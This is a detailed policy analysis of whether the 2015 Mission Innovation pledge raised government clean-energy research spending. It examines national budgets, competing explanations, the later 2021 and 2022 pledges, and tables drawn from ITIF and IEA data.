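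Nobody can observe what governments would have spent without the pledge, so researchers have to infer it. In *Evaluating the Impacts of Energy Innovation Policies* (2022), EGRD, an IEA expert group on research priorities, says a basic task of evaluation is to ask whether a result would have come about without the policy, and how quickly. The group adds that energy policies overlap so much that it is hard to trace a result to any one of them.

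### A study of eight economies

The most direct attempt to test whether the pledge raised spending is *Energy innovation funding and institutions in major economies* (2022), by Jonas Meckling, Clara Galeazzi, Esther Shears, Tong Xu and Laura Diaz Anadon, in *Nature Energy*. It covers China, France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States from 2000 to 2018. The researchers built one dataset of public spending on energy research, development and demonstration, and another of 57 public institutions that work on energy innovation, such as ARPA-E in the United States and the Carbon Trust in Britain. They also examined government documents for the reasons officials gave for spending more.

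Spending had been growing long before the pledge. In seven of the eight economies (all but India), public spending on all energy research rose by 84 percent, from $10.9 billion in 2001 to $20.1 billion in 2018, according to UC Berkeley's *New Study Examines Drivers of Government Investment in Energy Innovation*. The share spent on "new clean" technologies, which include renewables, hydrogen, storage and efficiency but not nuclear power, rose from 46 to 63 percent, according to the University of Cambridge. These figures imply that new clean spending grew about two and a half times, from $5.0 billion to $12.7 billion. The pledge could have affected only the last three years of that growth.

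Meckling and colleagues examined economic crisis, international cooperation and competition with China as possible causes of the growth. They found that cooperation through Mission Innovation was "associated with punctuated change" in clean-energy research spending, meaning a sudden jump after slower movement, while competition with China was associated with "gradual change". The University of Cambridge described significant increases in spending on both nuclear and new clean energy for at least three years after the launch, when the data end. It also described documents in which governments gave Mission Innovation as the reason for the increases.

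Neither university's announcement gives the size of the jump. For comparison, the IEA-based total that ITIF published in 2019 rose by $3 billion, or 15 percent, between 2016 and 2018. The Cambridge announcement also says the pledge led to the increases, a stronger claim than the "associated with" in the researchers' abstract.

### China, oil prices and stimulus spending

China increased its clean-energy research spending at double-digit rates in all but one year between 2003 and 2014, according to University of Cambridge researchers. As American and European solar and wind companies struggled to keep up, their governments increasingly cited Chinese competition as a reason to fund research. The researchers found that this argument was behind American spending after the 2008 crash, Germany's push into electric vehicles and the EU's Green Deal.

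Competition did not always raise spending. Research on onshore wind grew when Chinese firms entered the market. But solar panels are easy to ship, and after Chinese manufacturers had driven many Western ones into bankruptcy, the United States and Europe spent less on solar research for several years. One of the study's authors described this in Cipher News' *Global ‘coopetition’ accelerates public investment in energy innovation* (2022). (Breakthrough Energy, a partner of Mission Innovation, supports Cipher News.)

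China's influence was gradual and the pledge was sudden, which helps to separate their effects, but the two came close together. The researchers date China's emergence as a major competitor across clean technologies to 2014, a year before the pledge. Governments were also changing their institutions at about that time. Before 2014, 39 percent of the energy innovation bodies were partnerships with business, compared with 63 percent of those that governments set up or reorganised from 2015 onwards. Some of the jump in spending after 2015 could therefore be a delayed response to China. This can't explain China's own increase, which was the largest that any member reported.

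Oil prices are the traditional explanation, since expensive oil makes governments look for substitutes, as they did in the 1970s. But clean-energy research kept growing after oil prices fell in 2008, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that the old link seemed to be ending. It may even have reversed for some kinds of research. *National innovation capacity and the drivers of energy efficiency R&D in the OECD*, a statistical study of 1990 to 2022, found that higher oil prices consistently reduced research budgets for energy efficiency. If that holds more widely, the collapse in oil prices between 2014 and 2016 would have helped raise spending just as the pledge began. Zhang and colleagues say low prices pushed oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia and Mexico towards clean-energy research.

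The third candidate is the stimulus money that governments spent after the 2008 financial crisis. Meckling and colleagues found that it raised research spending on fossil fuels and nuclear power, but they found no statistically significant increase for new clean technologies. Zhang and colleagues describe a sharp rise in clean-energy research in 2009, when total public energy research grew by almost a third. Both accounts can be right if the clean-energy rise was too brief or too uneven to be statistically significant, and only a few countries kept their spending at the higher level.

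The stimulus ended too early to explain growth after 2016, but it affects the comparison because governments made the pledge when budgets had been falling from a post-crisis peak. Part of the later rise may have been an ordinary recovery.

### One launch date and no control group

All eight economies were founders of Mission Innovation, so the study can compare them with their own past but not with similar countries that did not join. Eight economies over three years give at most 24 yearly observations, all after the same launch date. Anything else that changed around the end of 2015 would look like an effect of the pledge.

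The Paris Agreement, which governments adopted at the same conference twelve days after the pledge, also gave them a reason to fund clean-energy research. Their promise to cut emissions applied whether or not they had joined Mission Innovation. Zhang and colleagues link the recovery in spending to both, but to support the link to Mission Innovation they cite an earlier commentary by two of the same researchers.

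The increase also started late. According to the IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets Data Explorer* (2023), global public spending on low-carbon energy research fell for two years before it rebounded in 2017. A one-year delay is plausible, since most governments had settled their 2016 budgets by the launch or soon after. But it leaves only two years of growth in the study's data. The American figures are also less reliable from 2016 onwards, because they are IEA estimates.

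Spending growth soon faltered in two of the eight economies. China slowed its spending in 2019, and India's fell by almost 30 percent after rising 44 percent the year before, as Zdenka Myslikova and Amy Myers Jaffe (2020) of Tufts University reported in a commentary for the Thomson Reuters Foundation. A study that ended a year later might have found a smaller jump in both countries.

The usual way to estimate the pledge's effect without a control group is to subtract the growth in non-members' spending from the growth in members' spending. That is hard here because the founders alone supplied about 80 percent of the world's public money for clean-energy research. ITIF's table includes two countries that were not members during the first phase, Belgium and Spain. Their combined spending rose by 30 percent between 2015 and 2020, slightly more than the members' 27 percent. Two countries are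 far too few to show that the pledge did nothing, however, because a change in one budget can transform the result. Spain's budget then jumped from $149 million to $1,157 million in one year. New Zealand and Slovakia were also non-members and had doubled their spending according to ITIF's 2022 count, but their energy research budgets in 2018 were only about $21 million and $8 million.

Smaller members offer a better comparison, because they made the same promise. They did not significantly increase their funding, according to the Cipher News column. ITIF's table shows the same pattern:

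| Members in ITIF's table | 2015 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six of the eight large economies (no data for China and India) | $14.7 billion | $19.0 billion | +29% |
| Eleven other countries | $3.7 billion | $4.2 billion | +11% |
| The same eleven without Canada | $3.2 billion | $3.2 billion | +3% |

If the pledge had raised spending by itself, it should have had some effect in the smaller countries too. Large economies had more to gain or lose in competition with China, so the pledge may have worked mainly where governments already had that reason to spend. The study similarly credits a mix of cooperation and competition, which it calls "coopetition".

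### What governments had already decided

Government documents that cite Mission Innovation, such as Canada's 2017 budget, are useful evidence because they link the pledge to particular spending. But officials have an incentive to credit a popular international promise for money they would have spent anyway. The Dutch government openly based its doubling on a 2013 agreement. Britain and Japan announced their plans days before the launch. They may have acted regardless of the pledge, or they may have acted early because they knew it was coming.

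Much of the rise in ITIF's table is plausibly explained by something other than the pledge. Excluding Belgium and Spain, spending grew by $5.6 billion. The United States accounts for $2.4 billion of that, which Congress approved after the White House had abandoned the pledge. The EU accounts for another $0.9 billion, which the IEA attributes to Horizon 2020, a seven-year research programme that began in 2014. The European Commission could still move money towards energy within the programme, but the programme's overall budget was set before the Paris summit. Japan's $0.4 billion increase may come mostly from a change in its statistics, and the Dutch increase was $0.1 billion.

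That leaves about $1.7 billion, or 8 percent of what members spent in 2015. Some of this also has causes other than the pledge. Germany planned to budget 45 percent more for 2018 to 2022 than for the previous five years, and Zhang and colleagues attribute its growing budget to its national strategy for replacing nuclear power and coal.

The $1.7 billion is not an estimate of the pledge's effect, because it leaves out China and India and because the pledge may have strengthened the case for spending in the United States or the European Union. Still, given this figure, a large effect would be hard to demonstrate from these budgets. A modest effect, concentrated in a few large economies, fits the evidence better than a large effect or none.

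Global low-carbon research spending kept growing after Mission Innovation's doubling target expired, reaching a new high of $35.5 billion in 2022, according to the IEA. Either the pledge had raised budgets permanently, or other causes had been driving the growth throughout. More recent evidence points to competition and security. In a survey for the IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* (2026), 80 percent of experts put energy security among the top three drivers of energy innovation in 2025, ahead of emissions.

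The growth has since weakened. According to EERA, an alliance of European research institutes, global public spending on energy research of all kinds fell in 2024, and the IEA expected it to fall another 2 percent in 2025, to $55 billion. GreenTech Lead's *IEA highlights steady growth in global public investment in clean energy innovation* reports that budgets among IEA members still rose by 1 percent in 2024, the eighth yearly increase in a row.

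### "Talk with little action", or a success

ITIF concluded in 2023 that Mission Innovation had "mostly been talk with little action". Kelly Sims Gallagher and Zdenka Myslikova of Tufts University had judged it much more favourably three years earlier. They wrote in *The Important Outcomes of Mission Innovation*, a summary of their *Nature Energy* commentary "Mission Innovation is mission critical", that the programme had missed its target but "should still be considered a success".

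| | Growth in spending | Main standard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 12% in 2015–18; 27% in 2015–20 by its own table | The promise to double | Mostly talk |
| Gallagher and Myslikova | Almost 40% since 2015 | Higher spending and cheaper technology | A success |
| Meckling and colleagues | A significant rise in eight large economies to 2018 | Whether cooperation was linked to more spending | A real increase, but too small for climate goals |

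All three agree that members failed to double their spending. They also agree, more than their verdicts suggest, that the pledge had some effect. In 2019 ITIF wrote that Mission Innovation "has spurred greater government investment", though less than the group claimed. ITIF did not test whether the pledge caused the increase. In 2023 it criticized members more harshly for not keeping their promises, but did not address what would have happened without those promises.

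The factual disagreement is about how much spending grew. ITIF's figure of 12 percent comes from IEA data, which leave out China. The figure of almost 40 percent probably relies on what members told the Secretariat, since Myslikova and Jaffe, who also found growth of roughly 40 percent by 2018, listed Mexico and Chile among four members that had already doubled their spending. A year later, Zhang and colleagues, who include both Gallagher and Myslikova, used national sources and found that Mexico's spending had fallen. The 40 percent figure is therefore probably too high.

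In its 2019 commentary, ITIF said that spending had risen 12 percent in three years, after inflation, but had fallen as a share of GDP. These claims are hard to reconcile, because a 12 percent rise is 3.8 percent a year, faster than most of the economies in the IEA data were growing. They could both be true if ITIF averaged the countries' shares, because spending had dropped in much of Europe. By 2020 the share had risen 14 percent since 2015, according to ITIF, although the average share in its table rose only 8 percent, from 0.0469 to 0.0507 percent. The pandemic had also shrunk most economies that year, which raised the share without any new research money.

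The rest of the dispute is about what counts as success. ITIF argued that governments should double their spending relative to GDP, which is harder than what they had pledged. Anadon told the University of Cambridge that annual funding needed to at least double between 2010 and 2020 to put emissions cuts on a path to the two-degree goal. A government could have raised its budget because of the pledge and still failed both tests.

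Gallagher and Myslikova also cited results other than spending. Between 2015 and 2020 the cost of one common type of solar panel fell by an estimated 57 percent, and the cost of electricity from offshore wind by 24 percent. These reductions came too soon for the new research money to have caused much of them. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that scientific publications can lag funding by up to ten years, and that patents follow more than a decade after that. Myslikova and Jaffe acknowledged that the cost reductions built on research from before 2015. The same delay weakens one of ITIF's criticisms. ITIF cited a 39 percent fall in clean-energy patent applications between 2011 and 2016 as evidence that innovation was slowing, but nearly all of that fall came before the pledge could have funded any research.

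## Why most members fell short

Of the eighteen Mission Innovation members in ITIF's table, only the United Kingdom doubled its clean-energy research spending between 2015 and 2020. Five spent less in 2020 than in 2015. Possible explanations include the lack of any penalty, yearly budgets, changes of government, weak reporting, a single rule for very different countries, limits on how fast laboratories can absorb money, and the pandemic. Some of these applied equally to the United Kingdom, so they can't by themselves explain why the others did worse, and the budgets of individual members are a better guide.

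### Unequal starting points

Hannon warned in October 2016 that a flat doubling treated all members as if they were making the same effort. Since 1997, the year of the Kyoto climate treaty, Japan had spent $828 on energy research per million dollars of GDP, the United States $306 and Britain $110. Relative to GDP, doubling would therefore cost Japan more than seven times as much as Britain, and Britain would still spend only about a quarter of what Japan had spent before the pledge.

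Hannon doubted that heavy spenders would keep the non-binding pledge when they knew that others contributed far less. He suggested that governments consider requiring the lowest spenders to catch up, though he expected this to be "politically challenging".

His three examples turned out as he might have predicted. Britain, the lowest spender of the three, increased its budget the most and Japan the least. ITIF's figures allow the same check for every member with data, listed here from the highest starting share to the lowest:

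| Member | Share of GDP, 2015 | Share of GDP, 2020 | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 0.137% | 0.076% | −41% |
| France | 0.085% | 0.094% | +10% |
| Norway | 0.077% | 0.073% | −1% |
| Japan | 0.065% | 0.076% | +15% |
| Denmark | 0.062% | 0.051% | −12% |
| South Korea | 0.054% | 0.055% | +12% |
| Austria | 0.051% | 0.057% | +13% |
| Sweden | 0.046% | 0.052% | +20% |
| Germany | 0.043% | 0.052% | +26% |
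| Brazil | 0.042% | 0.046% | +8% |
| Italy | 0.039% | 0.042% | +2% |
| United States | 0.038% | 0.048% | +36% |
| Canada | 0.037% | 0.056% | +56% |
| Netherlands | 0.035% | 0.051% | +54% |
| United Kingdom | 0.022% | 0.049% | +113% |
| European Union | 0.016% | 0.022% | +40% |
| Australia | 0.014% | 0.009% | −23% |
| Chile | 0.005% | 0.002% | −52% |

The nine members with the highest starting shares raised their spending by 5 percent on average, and the other nine by 26 percent. Spending grew fastest in Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, which all started in the lower half. But Australia and Chile, which started lowest, made two of the three deepest cuts.

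Australia and Chile obscure the pattern. Across all eighteen countries, the correlation between starting share and growth is −0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1, too weak to distinguish from chance in a group this small. Without those two, it is −0.74, which is strong. If they are included and Finland is left out, it is only −0.08. Some of the pattern may also be a statistical artefact, since a country whose 2015 budget happened to be unusually low would tend to show fast growth afterwards.

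The shares are rough. ITIF appears to have divided spending in 2022 prices by GDP in 2015 prices, which makes the American share about a fifth too high. The error affects both years equally, so it matters little for growth, but it does matter for any rule based on a fixed share of GDP.

### Three governments that cut

Finland made most of its cut before it joined. Its 2016 budget reduced total government research funding by €157 million, or 9.4 percent after inflation, according to Statistics Finland's *Cuts to government R&D funding in the budget for 2016* (2016). Tekes, the country's main funder of energy research, lost €107 million, and state research institutes lost €59 million. Public spending on energy research fell from €239 million in 2015 to €166 million in 2016, according to a review of Finnish energy policy by the IEA (2018). That drop accounts for most of the 41 percent fall in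 ITIF's table. The IEA attributed the cut at Tekes purely to the country's economic situation.

Finland joined Mission Innovation in November 2016 and promised to raise its spending from €54.9 million to €109.8 million by 2020. It had just cut €73 million, a third more than the promised increase. Its pledge covered only renewables, energy systems, storage and power grids, leaving out energy efficiency, which took 45 percent of its energy research money that year. Finland did count a new scheme for demonstration plants, according to Mission Innovation. The scheme was worth €40 million a year in 2017 and 2018, nearly three-quarters of the increase Finland needed. This probably explains how Finland could appear on Mission Innovation's June 2021 list of governments that had doubled their spending, even though its total spending had fallen by two-fifths.

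The Finnish baseline also weakens Hannon's argument. Doubling all of Finland's energy research spending would have cost another 0.11 percent of GDP by the IEA's figures, but Finland promised an increase of only about 0.025 percent of GDP. A country that already spent heavily could choose to double only a small part of its budget, so the rule was less demanding than it appeared.

When Denmark joined the pledge in Paris, it was cutting the programme it would later use to fulfil that pledge. A new government had taken office in 2015. Its finance minister promised tight spending and blamed the state of the budget on his Social Democratic predecessors, according to University Post, a Copenhagen student and staff newspaper. The Social Democrats objected to 1.4 billion kroner in research cuts, according to the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Agreement reached on distribution of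 research and innovation funds*. The energy minister, Lars Christian Lilleholt, called the criticism "over the top". "There is less money, but it is still a lot," he told reporters, as quoted in the Taipei Times (2015).

In December 2015 a Social Democratic member of parliament asked Lilleholt whether it was wise to cut the Energy Technology Development and Demonstration Programme (EUDP). The member quoted Serenergy, a company that expected 70 million kroner of exports and had called EUDP's support decisive. Lilleholt (2016) replied that public finances had proved weaker than was expected before the election, which had forced difficult choices. He added that under Mission Innovation the government would work towards 580 million kroner for clean-energy research in 2020, mainly through EUDP.

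Denmark defined its target as double EUDP's average funding for 2015 and 2016, so the baseline included the year of the cut. The government left the yearly increases to future budget talks with other parties, according to the Danish Ministry of Energy, Utilities and Climate's *Fakta om Danmarks engagement i Mission Innovation* (2016). In October 2016 Lilleholt was still only hoping that those parties would support the goal. A later agreement gave EUDP €45 million (about 335 million kroner), according to State of Green's *Denmark allocates EUR 200 million to green research*. This was well below the target unless the programme had other income. By ITIF's figures, total Danish spending fell from $187 million in 2015 to $165 million in 2020 and $85 million in 2022.

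Australia's shortfall came later and is harder to trace. Australia told Mission Innovation's Secretariat that its spending had risen 36 percent in two years, from $80.1 million to $108.6 million. ITIF's table shows a fall from $182 million in 2015 to $140 million in 2020. Australia left demonstration, power grids and some other work out of its baseline, so those areas may have shrunk while the rest grew. Or the early growth may not have lasted. The target is also uncertain, because Mission Innovation lists a baseline of A$108 million but a "doubling" to A$208 million, which is twice an earlier baseline of A$104 million.

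Australia's government expected most of its growth to come through the Australian Renewable Energy Agency (ARENA), according to Mission Innovation, but the agency was poorly placed to deliver it. RenewEconomy's *Australia's energy R&D is a mess* describes how a Labor government created ARENA in 2011 with opposition support, and how Tony Abbott's conservative government later tried to abolish it. Abbott and his successor, Malcolm Turnbull, whose government made the pledge, cut a total of A$1.3 billion from the agency, according to PV Tech's *ARENA provides AU$17 million for renewables R&D*.

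The law that set ARENA's budget provided grant money only until June 2022. The Australia Institute pointed out in *Fighting for the ARENA* (2020) that, because energy projects take so long to plan, the agency would in effect stop making new investments in mid-2020. In September 2020 the government promised ARENA another A$1.62 billion, too late to add much to that year's spending. Australian spending then rose to $229 million in 2021 and $300 million in 2022, by ITIF's count.

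### Germany and France

Germany and France both increased their spending without doubling it. German spending rose from $1,442 million to $1,815 million in ITIF's table, an increase of about 26%.

ITIF's figure probably understates the growth in German spending. According to Mission Innovation, three German programmes that began after the pledge count towards it but are missing from the data Germany sends to the IEA. The German pledge covered grants to individual projects and left out the regular funding of research institutes. Even with this narrower base and the extra programmes, Germany never appeared on Mission Innovation's lists of governments that had doubled their spending.

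France left roughly €500 million of nuclear research out of its pledge. According to Mission Innovation, it also began in 2015 to count basic research that its baseline had excluded. The change made the target easier to reach, but France still did not appear on the lists of members that met it. In ITIF's table, its total spending rose by 10 percent, from $2,069 million to $2,275 million.

Two years after the deadline, French spending reached $4,773 million, more than double the 2015 figure. Nearly all of the growth came in 2022. France had started with the second-highest spending as a share of GDP, so even a country that already spent heavily could double its budget if it chose to.

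### Budgets and elections

Denmark and Finland both made their cuts to save money. Finland reduced research funding in general rather than singling out clean energy. But a government that needs to save can still protect research. Britain cut its energy ministry's budget, yet doubled that ministry's innovation programme in the same spending review.

Yearly budgets made cuts easier, but longer budgets did not prevent them. Britain set its budget for several years and doubled its spending. Australia also wrote several years of funding into law, but its governments cut it anyway. In the United States, Congress had to approve the funding every year, and spending still grew by 36 percent.

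The European Union had the most secure funding of any member. It planned to raise clean-energy research spending from just under €1 billion in 2015 to almost €2 billion in 2020 within a seven-year programme, according to a Commission announcement republished by RI-LINKS2UA, a project on research links with Ukraine. In ITIF's table, EU spending rose by about $0.9 billion, close to the promised increase, but from a baseline of $2.2 billion, so the rise was 40 percent. A multi-year budget may have helped the EU carry out its plan, but the plan covered less than half of its spending.

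Changes of government explain even less. Denmark's new government made both the 2016 cut and the pledge. Statistics Finland described the cut at Tekes as a continuation of the previous government's cuts. In Australia, Abbott's coalition had taken over from Labor two years before Paris and governed throughout the pledge's five years. US spending grew even after a hostile president replaced the one who had made the pledge.

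### No penalty and weak reporting

No member faced a penalty for missing the target, so the absence of penalties cannot explain why Britain succeeded and Denmark failed. It may still have lowered spending in all member countries, but there is no similar pledge with a penalty to compare against. The national records are consistent with this possibility, since Denmark and Finland cut their spending and kept their membership, and Finland even received credit for doubling.

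Weak reporting helped governments avoid embarrassment. In May 2019 Mission Innovation described its members as "on track", five months after ITIF projected that they would fall far short. Australia had no figures for its target year until early 2022, more than six months after the group moved on to new goals.

Better reporting might not have changed the budgets. The Danish cut was public before the pledge's first year began. Newspapers covered it, the opposition attacked it and the minister had to defend it in parliament, but the government went ahead. American spending rose after the United States had stopped reporting to the Secretariat.

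The two explanations are also hard to separate, because accurate reports put little pressure on a government that loses nothing by missing its target. Finland's case is hard to untangle too. It had the highest starting share, a weak economy and a narrow baseline, and no other country among the eighteen members matches it in all but one of these respects. Denmark comes closest, but it also combined a high starting share with a drive to save money.

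### Absorption limits and the pandemic

Research needs trained people, laboratories and worthwhile proposals, which all take time to develop. If funding grows faster than they do, each extra dollar may achieve less. Zhang and colleagues considered this concern reasonable but found "no evidence yet" of this happening in energy research.

Finland's history suggests that members could have absorbed more research money. Its public spending on energy research more than tripled between 2005 and 2011, according to the IEA. Finland then kept spending around €250 million a year, far more than its pledge called for, until it cut the budget in 2016. Absorption limits cannot explain why any country cut its budget, and they are unlikely to explain the small increases in Italy or Brazil.

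They may matter more for large demonstration plants, where American money was slow to reach developers. The IEA's figures are of little help here because they show budgets, not how quickly or well researchers used the money.

The pandemic came too late to explain most of the shortfall. In the pledge's first year, public energy research budgets in IEA countries fell for the fourth year in a row, to $16.6 billion, according to the IEA. By September 2019, months before the first Covid cases, ITIF had concluded that members "have not come close" to doubling their spending. In a Thomson Reuters Foundation (2020) commentary, Myslikova and Jaffe also expected many members to miss their targets, based on spending figures governments had already submitted.

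In some countries, the pandemic brought more money for energy. According to Mission Innovation, Germany gave energy research additional funding during 2020 and set aside €9 billion of its recovery package for hydrogen, including €2 billion for international projects. Much of the hydrogen money was for building an industry, and little of it could have reached researchers by the end of the year. The pandemic may have held back some budgets elsewhere, but the national records contain no clear example.

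### Stricter rules for membership

In 2023, ITIF proposed that Mission Innovation expel any government that refuses to report accurate, timely and transparent data, or to increase clean-energy research spending at least twice as fast as GDP until that spending reaches 0.1 percent of GDP.

The floor would resolve Hannon's objection, because it would require the largest increases from the countries that spend least. To reach it from their 2020 levels in ITIF's table, France would need to raise its spending by about 6 percent, the United Kingdom would need to double its spending again, and Australia would need to increase its spending more than tenfold.

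The required pace is slow. If an economy grows by 2 percent a year, research spending has to grow by 4 percent a year, or 22 percent over five years. Members as a group had already achieved 27 percent. At the minimum pace, the United States would need about 38 years to reach the floor, and Australia would need more than a century.

Twelve of the eighteen members met the growth condition between 2015 and 2020, partly because the pandemic had shrunk their economies. Australia, Chile, Denmark, Finland, Norway and South Korea did not. The rule would therefore have expelled Finland and Norway, even though they still spent a larger share of their GDP on clean-energy research than nearly all the other members. It would have kept Italy, whose spending had risen by 2 percent.

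Much would also depend on whose figures the group used. ITIF's January 2022 report, *Mission Critical*, named Norway as the only country above 0.1 percent of GDP. The think tank's 2023 table puts Norway at 0.073 percent in 2020 and below 0.1 percent in every year shown. A government facing expulsion over such a number would have good reason to dispute it. ClearPath had proposed the more modest step of asking members to agree, as far as possible, on common definitions of clean-energy research.

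The main objection to strict terms is that fewer governments might have joined. Nobody can say which ones would have stayed out, but the pledge would probably have covered much less of the world's research spending. A requirement to report in the IEA's format could have kept out China and India, and a reporting rule would have removed the United States during years when its spending was rising.

Expelling members such as Denmark and Finland while they were cutting their spending would have lost the pledge little money, because they were adding nothing to the total. The threat of expulsion might also have swayed some members. The Danish ministry told companies that only firms from participating countries would have access to the private investors' money, and the Trump administration kept its seat after dropping the funding goal. But the threat probably would not have changed Finland's 2016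 budget, since the country had not yet joined and was cutting research of every kind.

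## The pledges that followed in 2021 and 2022

On 31 May 2021, two years before ITIF proposed stricter membership rules, Mission Innovation's members agreed on looser ones in a statement for a second phase, which they launched in June. The statement says each member "seeks to sustain, and wherever possible increase" its investment in clean-energy RD&D. In September 2022, sixteen countries and the European Commission pledged $94 billion for demonstration plants. This pledge had a fixed sum and a date, so it offers a test of whether clearer terms work better.

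### From "double" to "sustain"

The 2021 statement kept the word "seek" from 2015 but dropped the terms that outsiders could measure. It gives no percentage or baseline, and its only deadline is the end of the second phase, which members planned to last ten years. A government could freeze its budget for that whole period and still keep the promise, even though 2 percent annual inflation would cut the budget's purchasing power by 18 percent.

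In the statement, Mission Innovation did not mention the doubling target or that members had missed it. It wrote that members "have committed to invest more and work together", credited them with the extra $5.8 billion a year, and referred to "the success of the first phase".

Members also changed which of their promises were firm. In 2015 they committed to yearly reporting and left joint research optional. In their 2021 statement, they pledged that each member "will actively participate" in at least one major joint initiative, in a leadership role, but dropped the request for yearly spending data. Members instead report on the progress of a national plan, at no set interval.

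Some members did not even sustain their spending. The table that ITIF published in 2023 has inflation-adjusted 2022 figures for fourteen members. Six of them (Chile, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United States) spent less in 2022 than in 2020, and eight spent less than in 2021. The statement does not specify which year to use as the baseline. American spending fell only 1 percent from 2020, and without the inflation adjustment it rose, while Danish spending fell by almost half.

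Together the fourteen spent $2.9 billion more in 2022 than in 2020, an increase of 14 percent. France accounts for $2.5 billion of that increase. Spending by the other thirteen rose by 2 percent.

### Missions and national pathways

Members adopted joint technology programmes called Missions and national plans called innovation pathways in place of a numerical target. The Missions replaced the first phase's Innovation Challenges, which, according to ITIF, had neglected some of the sectors where emissions are hardest to cut. In each Mission, governments, companies, investors and research institutes work together towards a goal for the cost, performance or scale of a technology. Their subjects include clean hydrogen, carbon dioxide removal, biorefineries and zero-emission shipping.

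Each member sets out in its pathway what innovation it needs until at least 2030, how it plans to get it, how it will measure the outcome and how it prefers to work with others. The pathway does not have to include a spending figure. Each member chooses its own measure of success, much as it earlier chose its own baseline.

Members justified the new approach by citing the urgency of net-zero targets. They wrote that every sector needed affordable clean technology within the decade, and that ambitious goals could lead to "tipping points" after which companies would adopt new technologies faster.

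There is a reasonable case for judging results instead of spending. Spending is only an input, and in the first phase a government could easily double a small part of its budget and leave the rest alone. The price of clean hydrogen does not depend on which baseline a government chooses. But under a shared price goal, no single government has a task that outsiders can see it fail. Results also come slowly. Outsiders can see a budget cut within a year or two, but the damage from a cut made in 2022 might not show until after the second phase has ended.

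The members set up a Technical Advisory Group to review the Missions. The group presented a favourable second annual review in Seoul in April 2025. In a summary published by Mission Innovation, the group wrote that the Missions had taken time to become established but were now "going from strength to strength". Mission Innovation lists highlights including a competition on carbon dioxide removal, a survey of research priorities for hydrogen, and a project called "Five Demos on Five Continents".

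In 2024, Mission Innovation also launched awards for innovation in energy-intensive industries. According to the IEA, the 2025 winners included Polar Night Energy, a Finnish company that stores heat for industry in sand.

Such activities can help researchers find partners and avoid duplicating each other's work, but they are still far from achieving the promised tipping points. A survey of priorities does not lower the price of hydrogen, and even a successful demonstration is only a step towards doing so.

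### A fixed sum for demonstration plants

Governments announced the $94 billion pledge at the Global Clean Energy Action Forum in Pittsburgh, where Mission Innovation met with the Clean Energy Ministerial, a separate forum of governments on energy policy. They were responding to an IEA estimate that governments needed to spend at least $90 billion by 2026 on demonstrating the technologies for a net-zero energy system in 2050. The IEA had based the estimate on a scenario that models the progress of about six hundred technologies. Steelmaking, for example, produces about 8 percent of all emissions, and some steelmakers are considering plants that run on hydrogen or electricity instead of coal.

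The national promises behind the $94 billion total were loose, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Global Clean Energy Technology Demonstration Challenge* (2025), although a fixed total had looked easier to check than the doubling. The United States promised $21.9 billion. The European Commission promised €28 billion by 2027 for "clean energy innovation and deployment" but did not specify how much was for demonstration. Germany was listed as a participant but gave no details, and Japan's pledge is not public.

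A euro was worth about a dollar at the time, so if the $94 billion included the whole European sum, Europe's share was about 30 percent. The total exceeded the IEA's minimum by only $4 billion, and would have fallen below it if the Commission spent more than about a seventh of its money on deployment.

### What the Council on Foreign Relations could trace

The Council's researchers used the IEA's database of demonstration projects, which combines submissions from governments with the agency's own searches. From about 350 active projects, they kept the 178 that were in countries that had joined the pledge, advanced a technology in the net-zero scenario, fitted the pledge's timing and had got beyond the first announcement.

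Only 77 of the 178 had any information about public funding. The funding listed for those 77 came to about $10 billion, or 11 percent of the pledge. The Council on Foreign Relations put total funding for demonstration projects at around $24 billion, but warned that many public and private contributions were missing.

Missing data can explain only part of the shortfall. If the other 101 projects received as much on average as the 77 did, about $130 million each, public funding would come to $23 billion, a quarter of the pledge. For the total to reach $94 billion, those 101 projects would have needed more than $800 million each.

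The largest gap in the data may be in European projects. The EU Innovation Fund, which supports large demonstrations, reports that it has awarded €12 billion to more than two hundred projects, but the Council counted only two EU projects. The IEA may have listed some of the others under individual countries, and some may not meet its definition of demonstration. Even if all €12 billion were added to the $23 billion, the total would be well under half of what governments had pledged.

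Carbon capture accounted for 54 of the projects and almost $5 billion of the public money. Hydrogen accounted for 48 projects and over $3 billion. More than $2 billion of that, the largest planned outlay in the database, is due to go to a Japanese scheme to establish a large-scale hydrogen supply chain. Japan also intends to burn hydrogen in a full-size power plant. Biofuels and floating offshore wind had the next most projects. Germany had 21 projects, mainly in industries where it is already strong, but funding figures were available for only seven, which total about $800 million.

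The pledge's list of signatories is a poor guide to where governments are building demonstration plants, because China did not join. The IEA found 34 demonstration projects there, without funding figures. In March 2025 the Chinese government announced funding for 101 more, after 47 the year before.

The Council called progress "at best, uneven" and warned that some of it might be illusory. It found the initial promises vague and the later reports full of gaps. Governments had pledged money, but most projects had no financial report. The researchers thought these omissions understandable, because the projects are technically complex and mix public with private funds. But they also blamed "an underlying flaw in the pledge itself".

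The review came a year before the IEA's 2026 date, and large plants take years to plan, so some of the money may have come later. However, the count did not yet reflect the American cancellations.

### Busan, and spending in 2025 and 2026

Mission Innovation held its tenth ministerial meeting in Busan, South Korea, from 25 to 27 August 2025, again alongside the Clean Energy Ministerial. Asia Business Daily's *Clean Energy Ministerial Opens in Busan* (2025) reported that more than 1,000 people were due to attend, including delegations from 41 countries. Mission Innovation's *MI-10* lists a tenth-anniversary impact report and an impact statement among the meeting's documents.

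The new commitments at Busan concerned cooperation. The Netherlands joined the Carbon Dioxide Removal Mission, according to the Clean Energy Ministerial (2025). The UN Industrial Development Organization signed a declaration to share knowledge and help developing countries finance innovation, according to Mission Innovation's *Our collaborators*. Mission Innovation also marked its anniversary by forming an alliance with European research-funding partnerships. The DUT Partnership (2026), a European programme for research on cities, described the alliance as "a shift from ambition to implementation". The European partnerships plan joint calls for proposals.

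Public spending had meanwhile stopped growing. The IEA estimates that governments worldwide spent $55 billion on energy research and demonstration in 2024, 78 percent of it on low-emission technologies. Total spending was 70 percent higher than in 2015 after inflation. It grew by an average of 6 percent a year, a rate that doubles spending in about twelve years.

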